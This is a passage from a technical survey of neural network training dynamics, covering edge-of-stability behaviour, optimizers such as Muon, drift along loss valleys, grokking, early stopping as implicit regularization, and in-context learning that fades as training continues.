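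These runs show that too much curvature can make a large model's training fail, but not that the curvature stays near 38/η during training, because the plotted curvature is normalized and the failed runs crossed the limit. The peak step size was also 0.008, twenty times the 0.0004 that Ramasinghe and colleagues describe as common for models of this kind.

### Muon

Muon, an optimizer that developers increasingly use for language models, treats each weight matrix as a whole. It keeps the gradient matrix's singular directions and sets its nonzero singular values to approximately one. The length of each update then depends on the step size η and hardly at all on the size of the gradient. If η is constant, such an optimizer can't settle at a minimum unless it lands exactly on it.

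Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Muon Sublates the Edge of Stability in LLM Pretraining*, studied Muon in language models with 22 million, 130 million and 1 billion weights, mostly without momentum. Let G be the full gradient and ‖G‖ the sum of its singular values. A full-batch step would lower the loss by η‖G‖ if the loss were a plane. A mini-batch step achieves only a fraction ρ of this on average. With s for the curvature along the step, divided by ‖G‖, the expected change in the loss is

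½η²‖G‖(s − 2ρ/η)

so the loss stops falling on average when s reaches 2ρ/η. If η is 0.02 and ρ is 0.1, that limit is 10. The corresponding limit for generalized sharpness, the highest curvature in any direction that Muon could take, again divided by ‖G‖, is 2/η, or 100.

They trained the 130-million-weight model with batches of 32 sequences and four peak step sizes. In all four runs the curvature along the step stayed near 2ρ/η, and the generalized sharpness was much higher and approached 2/η while the step size was constant. The first match follows partly from the formula. When steps have a fixed length and the loss falls slowly, the average change in loss per step must be close to zero, which implies a curvature along the step near 2ρ/η. The match for generalized sharpness is stronger evidence of an edge, because the formula doesn't require it.

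The weights didn't jump back and forth between two points, though. The median cosine of the angle between successive steps in these runs was between −0.048 and −0.032, whereas exact reversal would give −1. With momentum of 0.95 it was 0.71, so successive steps pointed in broadly similar directions, yet s stayed near its limit. In the runs with 1 billion weights, on about 40 billion tokens each, s also stayed near 2ρ/η without the steps reversing. A theory of the edge as a two-point cycle therefore doesn't describe these models well.

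### Lowering the step size at the end

A smaller step size raises the limit, so the oscillation should die out. Cai and colleagues abruptly cut the step size of their smallest model from a peak of 0.002 to 60%, 45% or 30% of that peak, and none of the later checkpoints was at the edge. After a milder cut, to 70% of a peak of 0.008, the run was back at the edge at 26 of 36 later checkpoints. Meterez and colleagues gradually lowered the step size to a tenth of its peak. Their runs also left the edge, and the curvature began to grow again, as the sharpness did when Cohen and colleagues cut the step size in a full-batch run.

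So lowering the step size can make the weights stop moving before they reach a minimum. In the two-weight loss with the weak pull towards 2, for example, the weights oscillate around (1.42, 0.70) at step size 0.8. If the step size falls steadily to zero over 100 steps, the oscillation has nearly gone after about 20. But the weights drift slowly along the valley, and the first weight stops at about 1.6, well short of the minimum at 2. If the decay takes 1,000 steps instead, the first weight reaches about 1.97.

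The same arithmetic applies to a large model. Suppose Adam's preconditioned sharpness is 38/η when the decay begins, and the step size falls linearly to zero over T steps. The step sizes add up to ηT/2. In a direction whose curvature is k times lower than the sharpness, the distance from the minimum of a quadratic loss therefore shrinks by the factor

exp(−19T/k)

The decay in many of the runs by Cai and colleagues lasted 2,000 steps, which leaves about 2% of the distance if k = 10,000 and 97% if k = 1.5 million. Meterez and colleagues could resolve eigenvalues that far below the largest, and found a long tail of them. Their quadratic approximation is most accurate late in training, when it predicted the fall in the loss to within 10% for up to a tenth of the run.

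Flat directions matter only if a meaningful amount of loss remains in them. Meterez and colleagues estimated how the loss remaining at the end of training divides among the eigenvectors. Each eigenvector's share declined so slowly along the spectrum that most of the remaining loss appears to lie in the flat directions at the tail. Sampling noise in the gradient could produce a similar pattern, so this is only suggestive.

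The negative eigenvalues are more direct evidence. In the runs by Cai and colleagues, the most negative eigenvalue was about −850 before the decay and between −56 and −540 once the step size had fallen below half its peak. The loss was closer to a bowl by then, but it still curved downwards in some directions. The small language model that Zhang and colleagues trained is similar evidence, since its gradient didn't vanish under a decaying step size either.

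The decay also does not erase the effects of earlier training. Chen and colleagues took one checkpoint of the 130-million-weight model, continued training it with half, the same or double the step size, and then gave all three copies the usual decay. In the doubled copy, the curvature along the step differed from its limit by 88% at first and by 0.3% after 1,000 steps. This copy's loss rose at first, but it finished with a lower validation loss than the others. The 22-million-weight model behaved the same way. They ran each branch only once, so the ranking could change with another seed.

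## Movement along flat directions after the loss has settled

Lowering the step size ends the oscillation across the valley, but the weights can still move along its floor, where the loss hardly changes. Mini-batch noise can make them wander with no preferred direction. Noise or weight decay can also push them steadily in one direction. Wandering scatters different runs over the minima, which weakens route-independence, while a steady drift can bring them together, which supports it.

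### Wandering at constant loss

Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2021), in *The Limiting Dynamics of SGD*, trained five standard image classifiers for ten more epochs after they had finished training on ImageNet. Performance had converged, but the steps kept the same average length and the networks kept moving away from their starting weights. The squared distance grew in proportion to kᶜ, where k is the number of steps and c is 1 for a random walk with independent steps and 2 for steady motion in a straight line. For a ResNet-18, changing the step size, batch size or momentum moved c above or below 1. Larger steps lowered c because successive moves cancelled more.

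Kunin and colleagues explain this without any flat directions. They approximate the loss around the trained weights by a bowl, in which the weights swing along each eigenvector at its own rate and mini-batch noise keeps the swings going. The model predicts

average squared step = η²σ² tr(H) / (B(1 − β²))

where B is the batch size, β the momentum, σ² the strength of the noise and tr(H) the trace of the Hessian, which is the sum of its eigenvalues. They estimated σ² tr(H) from one run, and the formula then matched the runs with other settings, which suggests that all of them stayed in the same bowl. In a bowl, however, the distance must eventually stop growing, and this takes longest in the directions with the least curvature. Ten epochs are therefore too short to tell a slow return from endless wandering along a valley.

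### Label noise in the two-weight loss

A steady drift is easier to see in the two-weight loss. Suppose that at every step the training target is 1.5 or 0.5, chosen at random, instead of 1. This is label noise. Let r be the residual, the output minus the noisy target. The update takes a to a − ηrb and b to b − ηra, so, as at the edge of stability, it multiplies a² − b² by exactly

1 − η²r²

Here, though, the steps are well within the stability limit, and it is the noise that keeps r away from zero.

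With η = 0.1 and |r| = 0.5, the factor is 0.9975, so the imbalance halves in about 280 steps. Weights that start at (2, 0.5) are near (1.52, 0.66) after those 280 steps. After 2,000 steps, less than 1% of the imbalance is left and both weights are close to 1. The output fluctuates around an average close to 1, by roughly a quarter at first and a sixth at the end. These fluctuations make |r| larger on average, so the imbalance shrinks somewhat faster in a real run.

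Without label noise the weights would stay at (2, 0.5), and a² − b² would stay constant even with label noise if the steps were infinitely small. More generally, continuous symmetries of the loss produce conserved quantities such as a² − b². Ziyin, Xu and Chuang (2025) prove in *Neural Thermodynamics* that finite steps and gradient noise break nearly all of these symmetries, apart from rotations. Explanations that rely on conservation laws are therefore exact only for infinitely small steps.

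### What label noise minimizes

Blanc, Gupta and colleagues (2019) gave the first general result in *Implicit regularization for deep neural networks driven by an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck like process*. It concerns the squared length of the gradient of the network's output with respect to its weights, averaged over the training examples. In the two-weight loss the output is ab and its gradient is (b, a), so this quantity is a² + b². They showed that, under label noise, weights with zero training error attract nearby runs only if they are a local minimum of this quantity among all weights with zero error.

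In their experiments, the drift changed the function the network computed. They trained small ReLU networks to fit a curve through 12 points. Without label noise, the resulting curves were complicated and varied with the random start. With label noise, all ten random starts led to simple curves that were straight wherever three neighboring points lay on a line. The curve became simpler long after the training loss approached zero, and its final length was about 4.3, compared with 5.2 without label noise.

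Damian, Ma and Lee (2021), in *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers*, extended this local result to whole runs. They proved that SGD with label noise, started near zero loss, comes close to a stationary point of

L(w) + λR(w), with λ = ησ²/B

where σ is the size of the label noise, and R is about a quarter of the trace of the Hessian when η is small. For the two-weight run this adds a penalty of about 0.006(a² + b²), nearly the same as the weight decay term 0.005(a² + b²) from earlier sections. Plain mini-batch SGD has no such drift once the network fits every example, because every example's gradient is then zero.

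Li, Wang and Arora (2021), in *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?*, distinguish slow drift along the valley from faster random motion across it. The random motion reaches a steady spread within about 1/η steps, while the drift advances by about η² per step and so takes about 1/η² steps to cover a noticeable distance. For a learning rate η of 0.001, these are about a thousand and a million steps. Their equation for motion along the valley has a random part, which comes from noise pointing along the valley, and a directed part. With label noise the random part vanishes, because a changed label pushes the weights only in directions that change an output.

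They apply the equation to a linear model with d inputs, of which only κ matter, and write each coefficient as the difference of two squared weights. SGD with label noise needs a number of examples proportional to κ ln d from any starting point, while gradient descent from large initial weights needs a number proportional to d. With 10,000 inputs of which ten matter, and ignoring constant factors, SGD with label noise needs about 92 examples and gradient descent needs 10,000.

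Engineers seldom randomize labels, but ordinary data can have a similar effect. Blanc and colleagues point out that label noise of fixed size is equivalent to ordinary SGD on a dataset that contains every example twice, with two different labels. In text, too, the same context can have different continuations, so no setting of the weights makes the gradient zero on every example.

### Whether SGD seeks flatness

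All this seems to support the common belief that the noise in SGD leads to flat minima. Xu, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?*, argue that flatness is a side effect. For small steps, they treat SGD as minimizing

L(w) + (η/4) E‖g‖²

where g is a mini-batch gradient and E the average over mini-batches. Along a valley L is constant, so the second term decides where the weights go. It measures how strongly the gradients fluctuate, which is related to curvature but is a different quantity.

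Adding a second output to the two-weight network shows the difference. Let the outputs for input 1 be ab, with target 1, and ac, with target 0. Every minimum has ab = 1 and c = 0, so all of them compute the same function. The trace of the Hessian at a minimum is 2a² + b², which is lowest, at 2.83, when a = 0.84 and b = 1.19. If the noise in the two labels has variances σ₁² and σ₂², the average squared gradient at a minimum is

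σ₁²b² + (σ₁² + σ₂²)a²

With equal noise, this is proportional to the trace, and SGD drifts to the flattest minimum. If the noise in the second label is ten times as large as in the first, SGD drifts to a = 0.32 and b = 3.17, where the trace is 10.2. The gradient with respect to c is proportional to a, so a small a limits how far the noisy second label moves c, and b has to be large to compensate.

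Xu and colleagues solve this problem for linear networks of any depth. The trace at the end of training doesn't depend on the initial weights. It is as low as possible only if the noise is equally strong in every output direction, and otherwise it can be arbitrarily large. The rule also held qualitatively in small ReLU networks, recurrent networks and transformers, where curvature rose with the imbalance of the noise and then leveled off. It probably leveled off because the runs were too short to reach the sharpest minima. When they switched a linear network from SGD to full-batch gradient descent, the sharpening stopped, which is good evidence that noise caused it. Progressive sharpening, by contrast, also occurs in full-batch training.

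They conjecture that the same effect sharpens language models, since a word like "the" is easier to predict than most nouns. Their theory covers only small step sizes and stable training, so it can't describe a run at the edge of stability. Still, their solvable case refutes the general claim that SGD prefers flat minima.

Ziyin, Xu and Chuang describe the endpoint another way, proving that noise tends to equalize the average squared gradients of adjacent layers, whereas weight decay equalizes the squared weights. In the network with two outputs, weight decay alone would lead to a = b = 1, whatever the noise in the labels. With both noise and weight decay, the endpoint is a compromise that depends on the step size and the strength of the decay.

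### Collapse onto smaller networks

Noise can also remove neurons. If all the weights into and out of a neuron are zero, then with most activation functions every example's gradient with respect to those weights is zero, so SGD can never change them. Similarly, two neurons in a layer with identical incoming and outgoing weights stay identical because they receive identical gradients. *Stochastic Collapse* (Chen, Kunin and colleagues, 2023) showed that gradient noise can drive the weights into states like these.

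The noise shrinks as the weights approach the trap, so each step multiplies the remaining distance by a random factor. If the factor is 1.05 or 0.95 with equal chance, one step of each multiplies the distance by 0.9975, so the distance typically shrinks even though its average stays the same. The two-weight drift works this way because each update multiplies a − b by 1 + ηr.

Strong noise can even hold the weights at a point that isn't a minimum. Near the origin, the saddle point of the two-weight loss, each update multiplies a + b by about 1 − ηr. With η = 0.1 and a target of 6 or −4, whose average is still 1, the factor is 1.6 or 0.6. The average factor is 1.1, so the average of a + b grows, as it should near a saddle point. But one update with each target multiplies a + b by 1.6 × 0.6 = 0.96, so a typical run that comes near the origin collapses onto it, and the network outputs zero. Ziyin,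 Li and colleagues (2024) show in *Type-II Saddles and Probabilistic Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent* that, for motion in one direction, SGD settles at such a point if and only if the average of log|1 − ηh| is negative, where h is the curvature of the mini-batch loss, here −6 or 4.

Chen and colleagues looked for collapse in two image classifiers, VGG-16 and ResNet-18, and found large groups of neurons with nearly identical weights. Larger step sizes usually left fewer independent neurons. The effect of batch size was more complicated, although the theory treats noise as depending on the ratio of step size to batch size.

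They also trained both kinds of network with step size 0.1 until the training loss and test accuracy leveled off, after about 10,000 steps, and continued for varying times before cutting the step size to 0.01. The longer they waited, the fewer independent neurons remained and the higher the test accuracy was after the cut. So while the loss and accuracy were level, the networks were still changing in ways that affected their later accuracy. The experiment doesn't prove that losing neurons caused the higher accuracy, since a longer run at a large step size could have other effects. Their analysis does supply a mechanism for linear networks. Noise keeps the network from learning the weakest patterns in the data, which are often accidental.

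### Weight decay and grokking

Weight decay moves the weights along the valley even without noise. With the penalty 0.005(a² + b²) and η = 0.1, each step multiplies a² − b² by about 0.998, so the imbalance halves about every 350 steps. In *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking*, Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir (2025) prove a general version for the penalty ½λ‖w‖² and very small steps. In the limit of small λ, the weights first follow the path they would take without the penalty, until they reach a set of minima. Then, on a timescale of order 1/λ, they move along this set in the direction that shortens the weight vector fastest.

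In the two-weight loss, this movement doesn't affect the output. It can affect the output of the earlier network, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, trained only on the input (1, 1) with target 1. If the weights start at (1, 0), weight decay slowly moves them to about (0.5, 0.5). The training output stays near 1, but the output on the new input (1, 0) falls from 1 to 0.5. Label noise can't cause this drift, since it always changes both weights by the same amount. Blanc and colleagues likewise found no effect of label noise on simplicity in ReLU networks with a single layer of trainable weights.

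This kind of drift probably explains many cases of grokking, in which a network fits its training data early but performs well on new data only much later. Alethea Power and colleagues coined the term in 2022 for small transformers learning modular addition, where the answer is the remainder after dividing a sum by a fixed number. *The Geometry of Grokking* (2025) shows the drift in a linear model with three weights that learns to add three numbers. Four runs from different starting weights all reached the plane of zero training loss, then moved straight to the shortest weight vector on that plane, which is close to (1, 1, 1), the weights that add correctly.

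Boursier and colleagues give a larger example, in which a network must fill in the missing half of a 20 × 20 table. The full table has rank 3, so three patterns of rows and columns generate it. With λ = 0.001, the training loss was almost zero by time 1, but the network had filled the gaps with many spurious patterns. From about time 100, all but three of the patterns began to fade, and by time 10,000 the network had recovered the correct table.

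The theorem doesn't guarantee an improvement. If the true rule in the two-input example is to return x₁, the network starts out correct and weight decay makes it wrong. The theorem also doesn't cover classifiers that separate their training data, because it requires the weights to stay bounded without the penalty.

Boursier and colleagues write that, as far as they know, grokking in regression (predicting quantities rather than classes) requires weight decay. An experiment by Blanc and colleagues seems to be a counterexample, in which label noise takes the place of weight decay. They trained a model to recover a 100 × 100 matrix of rank 5 from 2,500 measurements. Training error fell quickly to zero with or without label noise. Test error stayed high without the noise. With it, test error also fell to zero, but over a much longer time, proportional to 1/η².

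Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, describe grokking as a move from a basin of weights that memorize to one of weights that generalize. They compare basins by their local learning coefficient, which, unlike the length of the weight vector, doesn't change when the weights are rescaled without changing the function. In two-layer networks learning addition modulo 53, with 100 seeds, the coefficient, estimated from training data alone, rose to a peak and then fell as accuracy on new sums improved. The trace of the Hessian followed the coefficient until accuracy leveled off, then rose again while the coefficient kept falling, so the weights were still changing after the network had learned to add.

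The basin account adds a reason why one basin might be preferable to another, but it doesn't explain when or how training moves between them, as Cullen and colleagues acknowledge. Their measured fall in the coefficient is also better evidence for the ranking of the basins than their formulas are. For 1,024 neurons, the formulas give the memorizing solution a coefficient of at most about 27,000 and a generic generalizing solution about 81,000, the reverse of the order the account needs. The first figure is calculated with one layer frozen, and the second would be lower if many neurons were redundant, which they allow for.

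### Which assumption fails

Under any of these drifts, the assumption of staying fails for the weights. Whether it also fails for the network's behavior depends on which property is being explained. Along the curve ab = 1, only explanations of the individual weights fail. In the half-filled table, the training examples fix the outputs only on the known entries, so citing a minimum of the training loss explains those outputs but not the outputs on the missing entries.

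A theorist can respond by citing a different optimum, either the shortest weights that fit the data or those with the smallest gradient fluctuations. The network would tend to stay there, and its endpoint would depend less on the start, which helps with route-independence. But the drift to this optimum takes about 1/λ units of time or 1/η² steps, and many runs end before that. In the two-input example, a run that stops at time 1/λ after reaching zero loss gives an output of about 0.68 on the input (1, 0). The first minimum gives 1 and the shortest gives 0.5, so explaining the 0.68 also requires the length of the run.

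## Early stopping and mechanisms that more training would remove

In the two-input example, explaining an output of 0.68 required knowing when the run had stopped. Engineers decide when to stop a run for practical reasons, and rarely because it has reached a minimum.

### Why training runs stop

The textbook reason to stop training early is a rising validation loss, which is the loss on data held out from training. Validation and training loss fall together until the network begins to fit chance patterns in the training set. Validation loss then rises while training loss keeps falling, so engineers keep the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss. Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani (2018), in *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares*, trace this practice in neural networks back to at least 1989.

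Developers rarely use validation loss to decide when to end pretraining, the long first phase in which a large language model learns to predict text. Training uses most of the text only once or a few times, so the loss on new text usually falls along with the training loss until the compute budget runs out.

In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind worked out how to split a budget between the number of weights n and the number of training tokens D. In their account the loss is roughly

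E + A/nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

and the cost is proportional to nD. At the best split, a 1% increase in n lowers the loss as much as a 1% increase in D, so

aA/nᵃ = bB/Dᵇ

Neither side is zero. A run of the best length for its budget therefore ends while more text would still lower the loss.

Developers have also trained small models for longer than this rule prescribes, because small models are cheaper to run. *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Singh, Chan and colleagues, 2023) described such "overtraining" as the favored way to get small models that perform well. Overtraining shrinks the last term of the formula but never makes it zero. Developers also have to plan the length of a run in advance if they want the step size to shrink towards the end. AI companies publish little about how they choose the length of their largest runs, so for the newest models this account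 is partly inferred from published recipes.

After pretraining, developers usually continue with reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers. The reward is often an imperfect score from another model, and too much optimization can produce bad answers that score well. Developers therefore limit how far the policy, meaning the probabilities that the model gives to possible answers, moves from where it started, either by stopping early or by adding a penalty for the distance. If two answers start out equally likely and one scores a point more, the best policy without a penalty always gives the higher-scoring answer, while the best policy with a standard penalty of strength 1 (on the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the starting policy) gives it 73% of the time. In this small case, training without the penalty and stopping when the model gives that answer 73% of the time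 produces the same policy.

### A stopped network as the optimum of another objective

That match between stopping and a penalty also appears in least-squares regression, the case that theorists understand best. The loss is a bowl, and each eigenvector of its Hessian can be treated separately. Let λ be the eigenvalue and w* the position of the minimum along that direction. If the weight starts at zero and the steps are very small, it follows

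dw/dt = λ(w* − w), so w(t) = (1 − e^(−λt))w*

where t is the step size times the number of steps. Ridge regression instead adds a penalty ½μw² and goes all the way to the optimum, which is λ/(λ + μ) times w*. With μ = 1/t, the two methods treat the directions in a similar way. At t = 1 they give:

| Eigenvalue λ | Fraction learned by time 1 | Fraction at the ridge optimum, penalty 1 | Penalty that would match exactly |
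|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.909 | 0.0005 |
| 1 | 0.632 | 0.5 | 0.582 |
| 0.1 | 0.095 | 0.091 | 0.951 |

Both methods learn the steep direction almost completely and the flat one hardly at all. Ali and colleagues prove that, at any stopping time t, the stopped run's expected squared error in the weights is at most 1.69 times that of ridge regression with penalty 1/t. If both methods use their best settings, and the error is averaged over possible true weights, the ratio is between 1 and 1.22. *High-dimensional dynamics of generalization error in neural networks* (2017) had already found that early stopping performs similarly to ridge regression with the best penalty, which no algorithm can beat under the paper's Gaussian assumptions.

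This result helps defenders of explanation by optimum, because the stopped weights, even if they are far from the minimum of the loss, are close to the minimum of the loss plus a simple penalty. Theorists can then apply what they know about ridge solutions, such as their small weights along flat directions.

Ali and colleagues also show that the stopped run is exactly optimal for a more complicated penalty, λ/(e^(λt) − 1) in each direction, which the last column of the table lists. Although exact, this result explains less than the ridge penalty does, because some penalty would fit even fractions picked at random. For any fraction f between 0 and 1, a penalty of λ(1 − f)/f makes f the optimum. With the ridge penalty, a single value set by the stopping time alone predicts the fraction in every direction.

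We only partly know how far such results extend beyond least squares. *On the connections between algorithmic regularization and penalization for convex losses* (2019) gives a nearly necessary and sufficient condition for rewriting an optimizer's whole path as a series of penalized optima, but only for convex losses, which have no separate valleys. *On Regularization via Early Stopping for Least Squares Regression* (2024) confirms that early stopping resembles ridge regression for linear models. It also notes that different step-size schedules can produce different paths, which may not reach the same lowest error.

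### Where the equivalence breaks down

Two copies of the two-weight network are enough to break the match. Give the first a target of 1 and the second a target of 0.5, and start all four weights at 0.01. With very small steps, the product p = ab in each copy follows

dp/dt = 2p(s − p)

where s is the target. The product stays near zero for a long time and then rises quickly, and it rises sooner for the larger target. At time 6.5 the products are 0.98 and 0.06, so one target is almost fully learned and the other has barely begun.

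Weight decay can't produce this pair. With the penalty ½μ(a² + b²), the optimal product is s − μ, or zero if μ is larger than s. A penalty small enough to keep the first product at 0.98 leaves the second at 0.48, and one large enough to reduce the second to 0.06 also reduces the first to 0.56.

The products averaged over the run up to time 6.5 do match the penalized optimum. They are 0.29 and 0.01, and the optimum for μ = 0.71 is 0.29 and 0. *Diagonal Linear Networks and the Lasso Regularization Path* (2025) establishes this kind of correspondence between the averaged path and the lasso optimum for a class of simple networks. The lasso penalty grows with the absolute size of each coefficient instead of its square. Engineers deploy the weights from the end of the run, though, and those are 0.98 and 0.06. According to the paper, nobody knows how to describe the corresponding effect in more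 complex networks.

*Canonical Regularisation of Wide Feature-Learning Neural Networks* (2026) extends the equivalence between early stopping and a penalty beyond linear models. It proves that, under gradient flow and with a loss that is strictly convex in the network's outputs, early stopping amounts to a penalty on the length of the path the weights have traveled. The penalty leaves the path unchanged but stops the weights when the gradient of the loss has shrunk to the strength of the penalty, where the total gradient is zero. A stopped network is therefore an optimum of the loss plus this penalty. But the length of the path depends on the route the weights took and can't be calculated from their final values alone, so explaining the network by this optimum still relies on its training history.

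Classification causes another difficulty, because on separable data the weights grow without bound and never reach a minimum. *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) studies linear classifiers that have more weights than training examples and are trained on noisy labels. As the number of training examples grows, stopping at a well-chosen time gives probabilities that approach the true ones. If training continues forever, the expected loss becomes infinite and the probabilities stay wrong. The proof uses the true weights to choose the stopping time, so it shows that a good time exists but gives no rule for finding it.

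The earlier run on the loss log(1 + e^(−w)), with step size 1, shows why. Suppose 90% of inputs of some kind have the label 1, and the only training example of this kind has it too. In that run, the model gives the label a probability of 0.90 after nine steps and 0.999 after a thousand. The model is calibrated on these inputs at step nine, but it would not be in the limit of training, where the probability is 1.

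A ridge penalty would also keep the weights finite, so the defender could cite the penalized optimum instead. For smooth convex losses, Wu and colleagues prove that when stopping time and penalty strength are suitably matched, the ratio of the stopped and penalized weight vectors' lengths is between 0.585 and 3.415, and the angle between them is at most 45 degrees. These bounds still allow the two vectors to differ considerably. In logistic regression with more weights than examples, the distance between the two paths shrinks to zero in one widely studied situation but can grow without limit in others.

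### An ability that fades while the loss falls

Training can change calibration by degrees, but it can also remove a whole way of solving a task. The best-studied example is in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt without any change to the weights. In a 2023 experiment, Singh and colleagues trained a transformer on a task it could solve either by using the prompt or by memorizing.

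The data were images of handwritten characters from 1,600 classes, with 20 images per class. Each prompt contained eight labeled images followed by a query image whose label the network had to predict. Three of the eight showed the same character as the query, so the network could copy their label. But each class kept the same label throughout training, so the network could instead store the labels in its weights.

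One test of in-context learning used prompts with two characters randomly labeled 0 and 1. Labels memorized in training don't help here, and guessing gives 50% accuracy. A second test removed the query's character from the examples, so only memorized labels could help.

An earlier study of the same setup had stopped after 500,000 steps, when in-context learning seemed well established. Singh and colleagues trained for up to 50 million steps. In-context learning peaked some time after step 500,000 and then faded, while accuracy on the second test slowly rose. The training loss kept falling throughout, even though the network already got every training prompt right, because cross-entropy still decreases as the network puts more probability on the right answer.

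Ordinary validation loss wouldn't have revealed the fading. There are about 10²⁷ possible prompts, so the network almost never saw one twice, and its training loss was already a loss on fresh data. The fading showed up only on prompts with new pairings of characters and labels.

The effect was robust within this kind of task. Depth made no consistent difference. Training with more classes slowed the fading, and so did making a few classes common and most rare, but neither prevented it. Singh and colleagues also replaced the images with word vectors from the LLaMA language models, and wherever in-context learning emerged, it later faded. They ran only two seeds per setting and did not test the effect in a large language model trained on text.

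An L2 penalty, or weight decay, seemed to stop the fading, at least for as long as the runs lasted. The fading returned when the penalty was too strong. This fading is roughly the reverse of grokking, although weight decay can favor the general solution in both cases.

### Why it appears and why it fades

In-context learning can appear during training even when the final strategy is different and shouldn't require it. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, looked inside a smaller transformer with two layers, using prompts of two labeled images and a query. Its final strategy was a hybrid. The network recalls which label the query's character had in training and picks that label out of the prompt, even if the prompt attaches it to the other character. Between about 3 million and 20 million training sequences,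 in-context learning and the hybrid strategy coexisted, with the balance shifting towards the hybrid.

In both strategies, attention heads in the second layer copy a label from the prompt to the output, and changes in the first layer cause the switch between them. When the researchers put the final second layer into earlier checkpoints, the behavior of all but the earliest hardly changed.

They then trained a new network on data that only in-context learning could solve, and it got stuck. Another network learned the same data quickly when its second layer was frozen at the final state from the ordinary run. In-context learning therefore appears partly because the hybrid strategy is already building a component that in-context learning needs. A second layer from a run that rewarded only the hybrid strategy also helped, but only if it came from the middle of that run, between about 10 million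 and 32 million sequences.

This account led to a successful prediction. The prompt normally showed a different drawing of the query's character, which made matching harder. When Singh and colleagues used the identical drawing, in-context learning no longer had a disadvantage in loss. It persisted in the small network and showed no sign of fading in a 12-layer one.

Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained a transformer to predict sequences from K Markov chains and varied K. Each chain was a random process with ten states in which the next state depends only on the current one. The network could memorize the K chains and work out which one it was seeing, or it could estimate the transition probabilities from the sequence itself, which also works for new chains. With fewer than about 94 chains, it never learned to estimate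 the probabilities from the sequence. With more, it learned to do so first and then, with enough training, memorized the chains.

The time before memorization grew roughly in proportion to 1/(7,000 − K)², where K is the number of chains, so it would be 36 times as long with 6,000 chains as with 1,000. Above about 7,000 chains, the network should generalize indefinitely. This upper threshold is an extrapolation, but a separate estimate based on the share of chains the network had memorized agreed with it.

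They also showed that the speed of learning decides the outcome at the lower threshold. Slowing down only the generalizing circuit roughly doubled the threshold. Giving part of the network the identity of the chain in its input, which speeds up memorizing, raised it tenfold. With 94 chains, some of 64 random seeds led to early generalization and others to none within 50,000 steps, so route-independence fails there too.

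Turnbull and Simon (2026), in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, argue that in-context learning can be an unfinished form of memorizing. In their task, a hidden vector of coefficients, drawn from a fixed pool, relates the inputs and outputs in each prompt. A model reaches the lowest training loss by recognizing which vector in the pool produced the prompt. Turnbull and Simon analyze kernel regression, a model whose features never change, and show that it learns this solution in pieces, starting with polynomials of low degree. The pieces up to degree three depend mainly on the mean and spread of the pool, and together they come close to fitting a regression to the prompt, which works for any vector. The later pieces depend on finer statistics of the pool and move the model towards memorizing.

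Transformers aren't kernel machines, so Turnbull and Simon tested the idea on 12-layer transformers trained on a pool of 256 vectors. They adjusted the pool to remove its kurtosis, a measure of how heavy its tails are, and kept the number of vectors the same. The transformers then generalized throughout the run, while those trained on an ordinary pool went on to memorize. Turnbull and Simon don't claim that their theory covers tasks other than linear regression. For this task, the optimum helps explain the stopped network, since the network has learned part of the optimal solution. But the complete solution, unlike that part, doesn't work on new vectors.

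### A trade-off between loss and complexity

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, try to predict, without looking at a network's weights, when it will generalize and when it will memorize. They use rational analysis, an approach from cognitive science that explains behavior as the best response to the data under certain limits. They trained each transformer on one of three tasks: estimating the mix of balls in an urn, linear regression, or classification. In each task, D is the number of different urns, regression problems or labeled items in training, and N is the number of training steps.

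They compare two ideal predictors. The memorizing predictor M assumes that every prompt comes from one of the D training tasks. The generalizing predictor G assumes that it comes from the wider distribution from which those tasks were drawn. A Bayesian learner would start with a preference for the simpler predictor and revise it as evidence accumulates. The logarithm of its odds for M over G is

η = γN^(1−α) ΔL − ΔK

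Here ΔL is G's average loss on the training tasks minus M's, and ΔK measures how much more complex M is than G. Wurgaft and colleagues estimate each predictor's complexity by compressing its code and stored data, and they raise the compressed size to a power β before taking the difference. The exponent 1 − α reflects that networks learn less from each additional step. The predicted output is a weighted average of M and G, with a weight of 1/(1 + e^(−η)) on M.

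For example, suppose α = 0.5, γΔL = 1 and ΔK = 100. The two predictors are then equally likely when √N = 100, or after 10,000 steps. At 8,100 steps the weight on M is 0.00005, and at 12,100 it is 0.99995. If more training tasks double ΔK and halve ΔL, the crossover moves to 160,000 steps.

The model fits very well for one with only three fitted parameters, α, β and γ. Wurgaft and colleagues fitted these separately for each of 72 combinations of task and architecture, each with 11 training runs, using 80% of the training lengths and task counts. Averaged over combinations, the model explained 97% of the variance in the transformers' outputs for linear regression, agreed with 92% of their answers in classification, and had a rank correlation of 0.97 with their outputs in the urn task. It also correctly predicted that the time until a network memorizes grows faster than linearly with D, though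 the last two observed times departed from the predicted curve.

In three classification conditions, however, the compression measure failed to capture how easily the networks memorized a few items, and the researchers multiplied the code size of G by five to correct for this. With a constant step size, the transformers often stopped moving towards M before they reached it. Lowering the step size brought them closer to the predicted curve, but in one experiment this worked with 500 warm-up steps and not with 5,000. The model also leaves out the start of training, when neither predictor describes the network.

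In form, this is an explanation by optimum. At each N, the favored predictor is the one that minimizes

loss + (complexity term)/(γN^(1−α))

so the weight on complexity shrinks as training goes on, just as the ridge penalty 1/t does. There is a different optimum for every length of run. The explanation needs the length of the run but not the sequence of states it passed through, so it asks for less history than Saphra's kind of explanation and more than a theory of minima.

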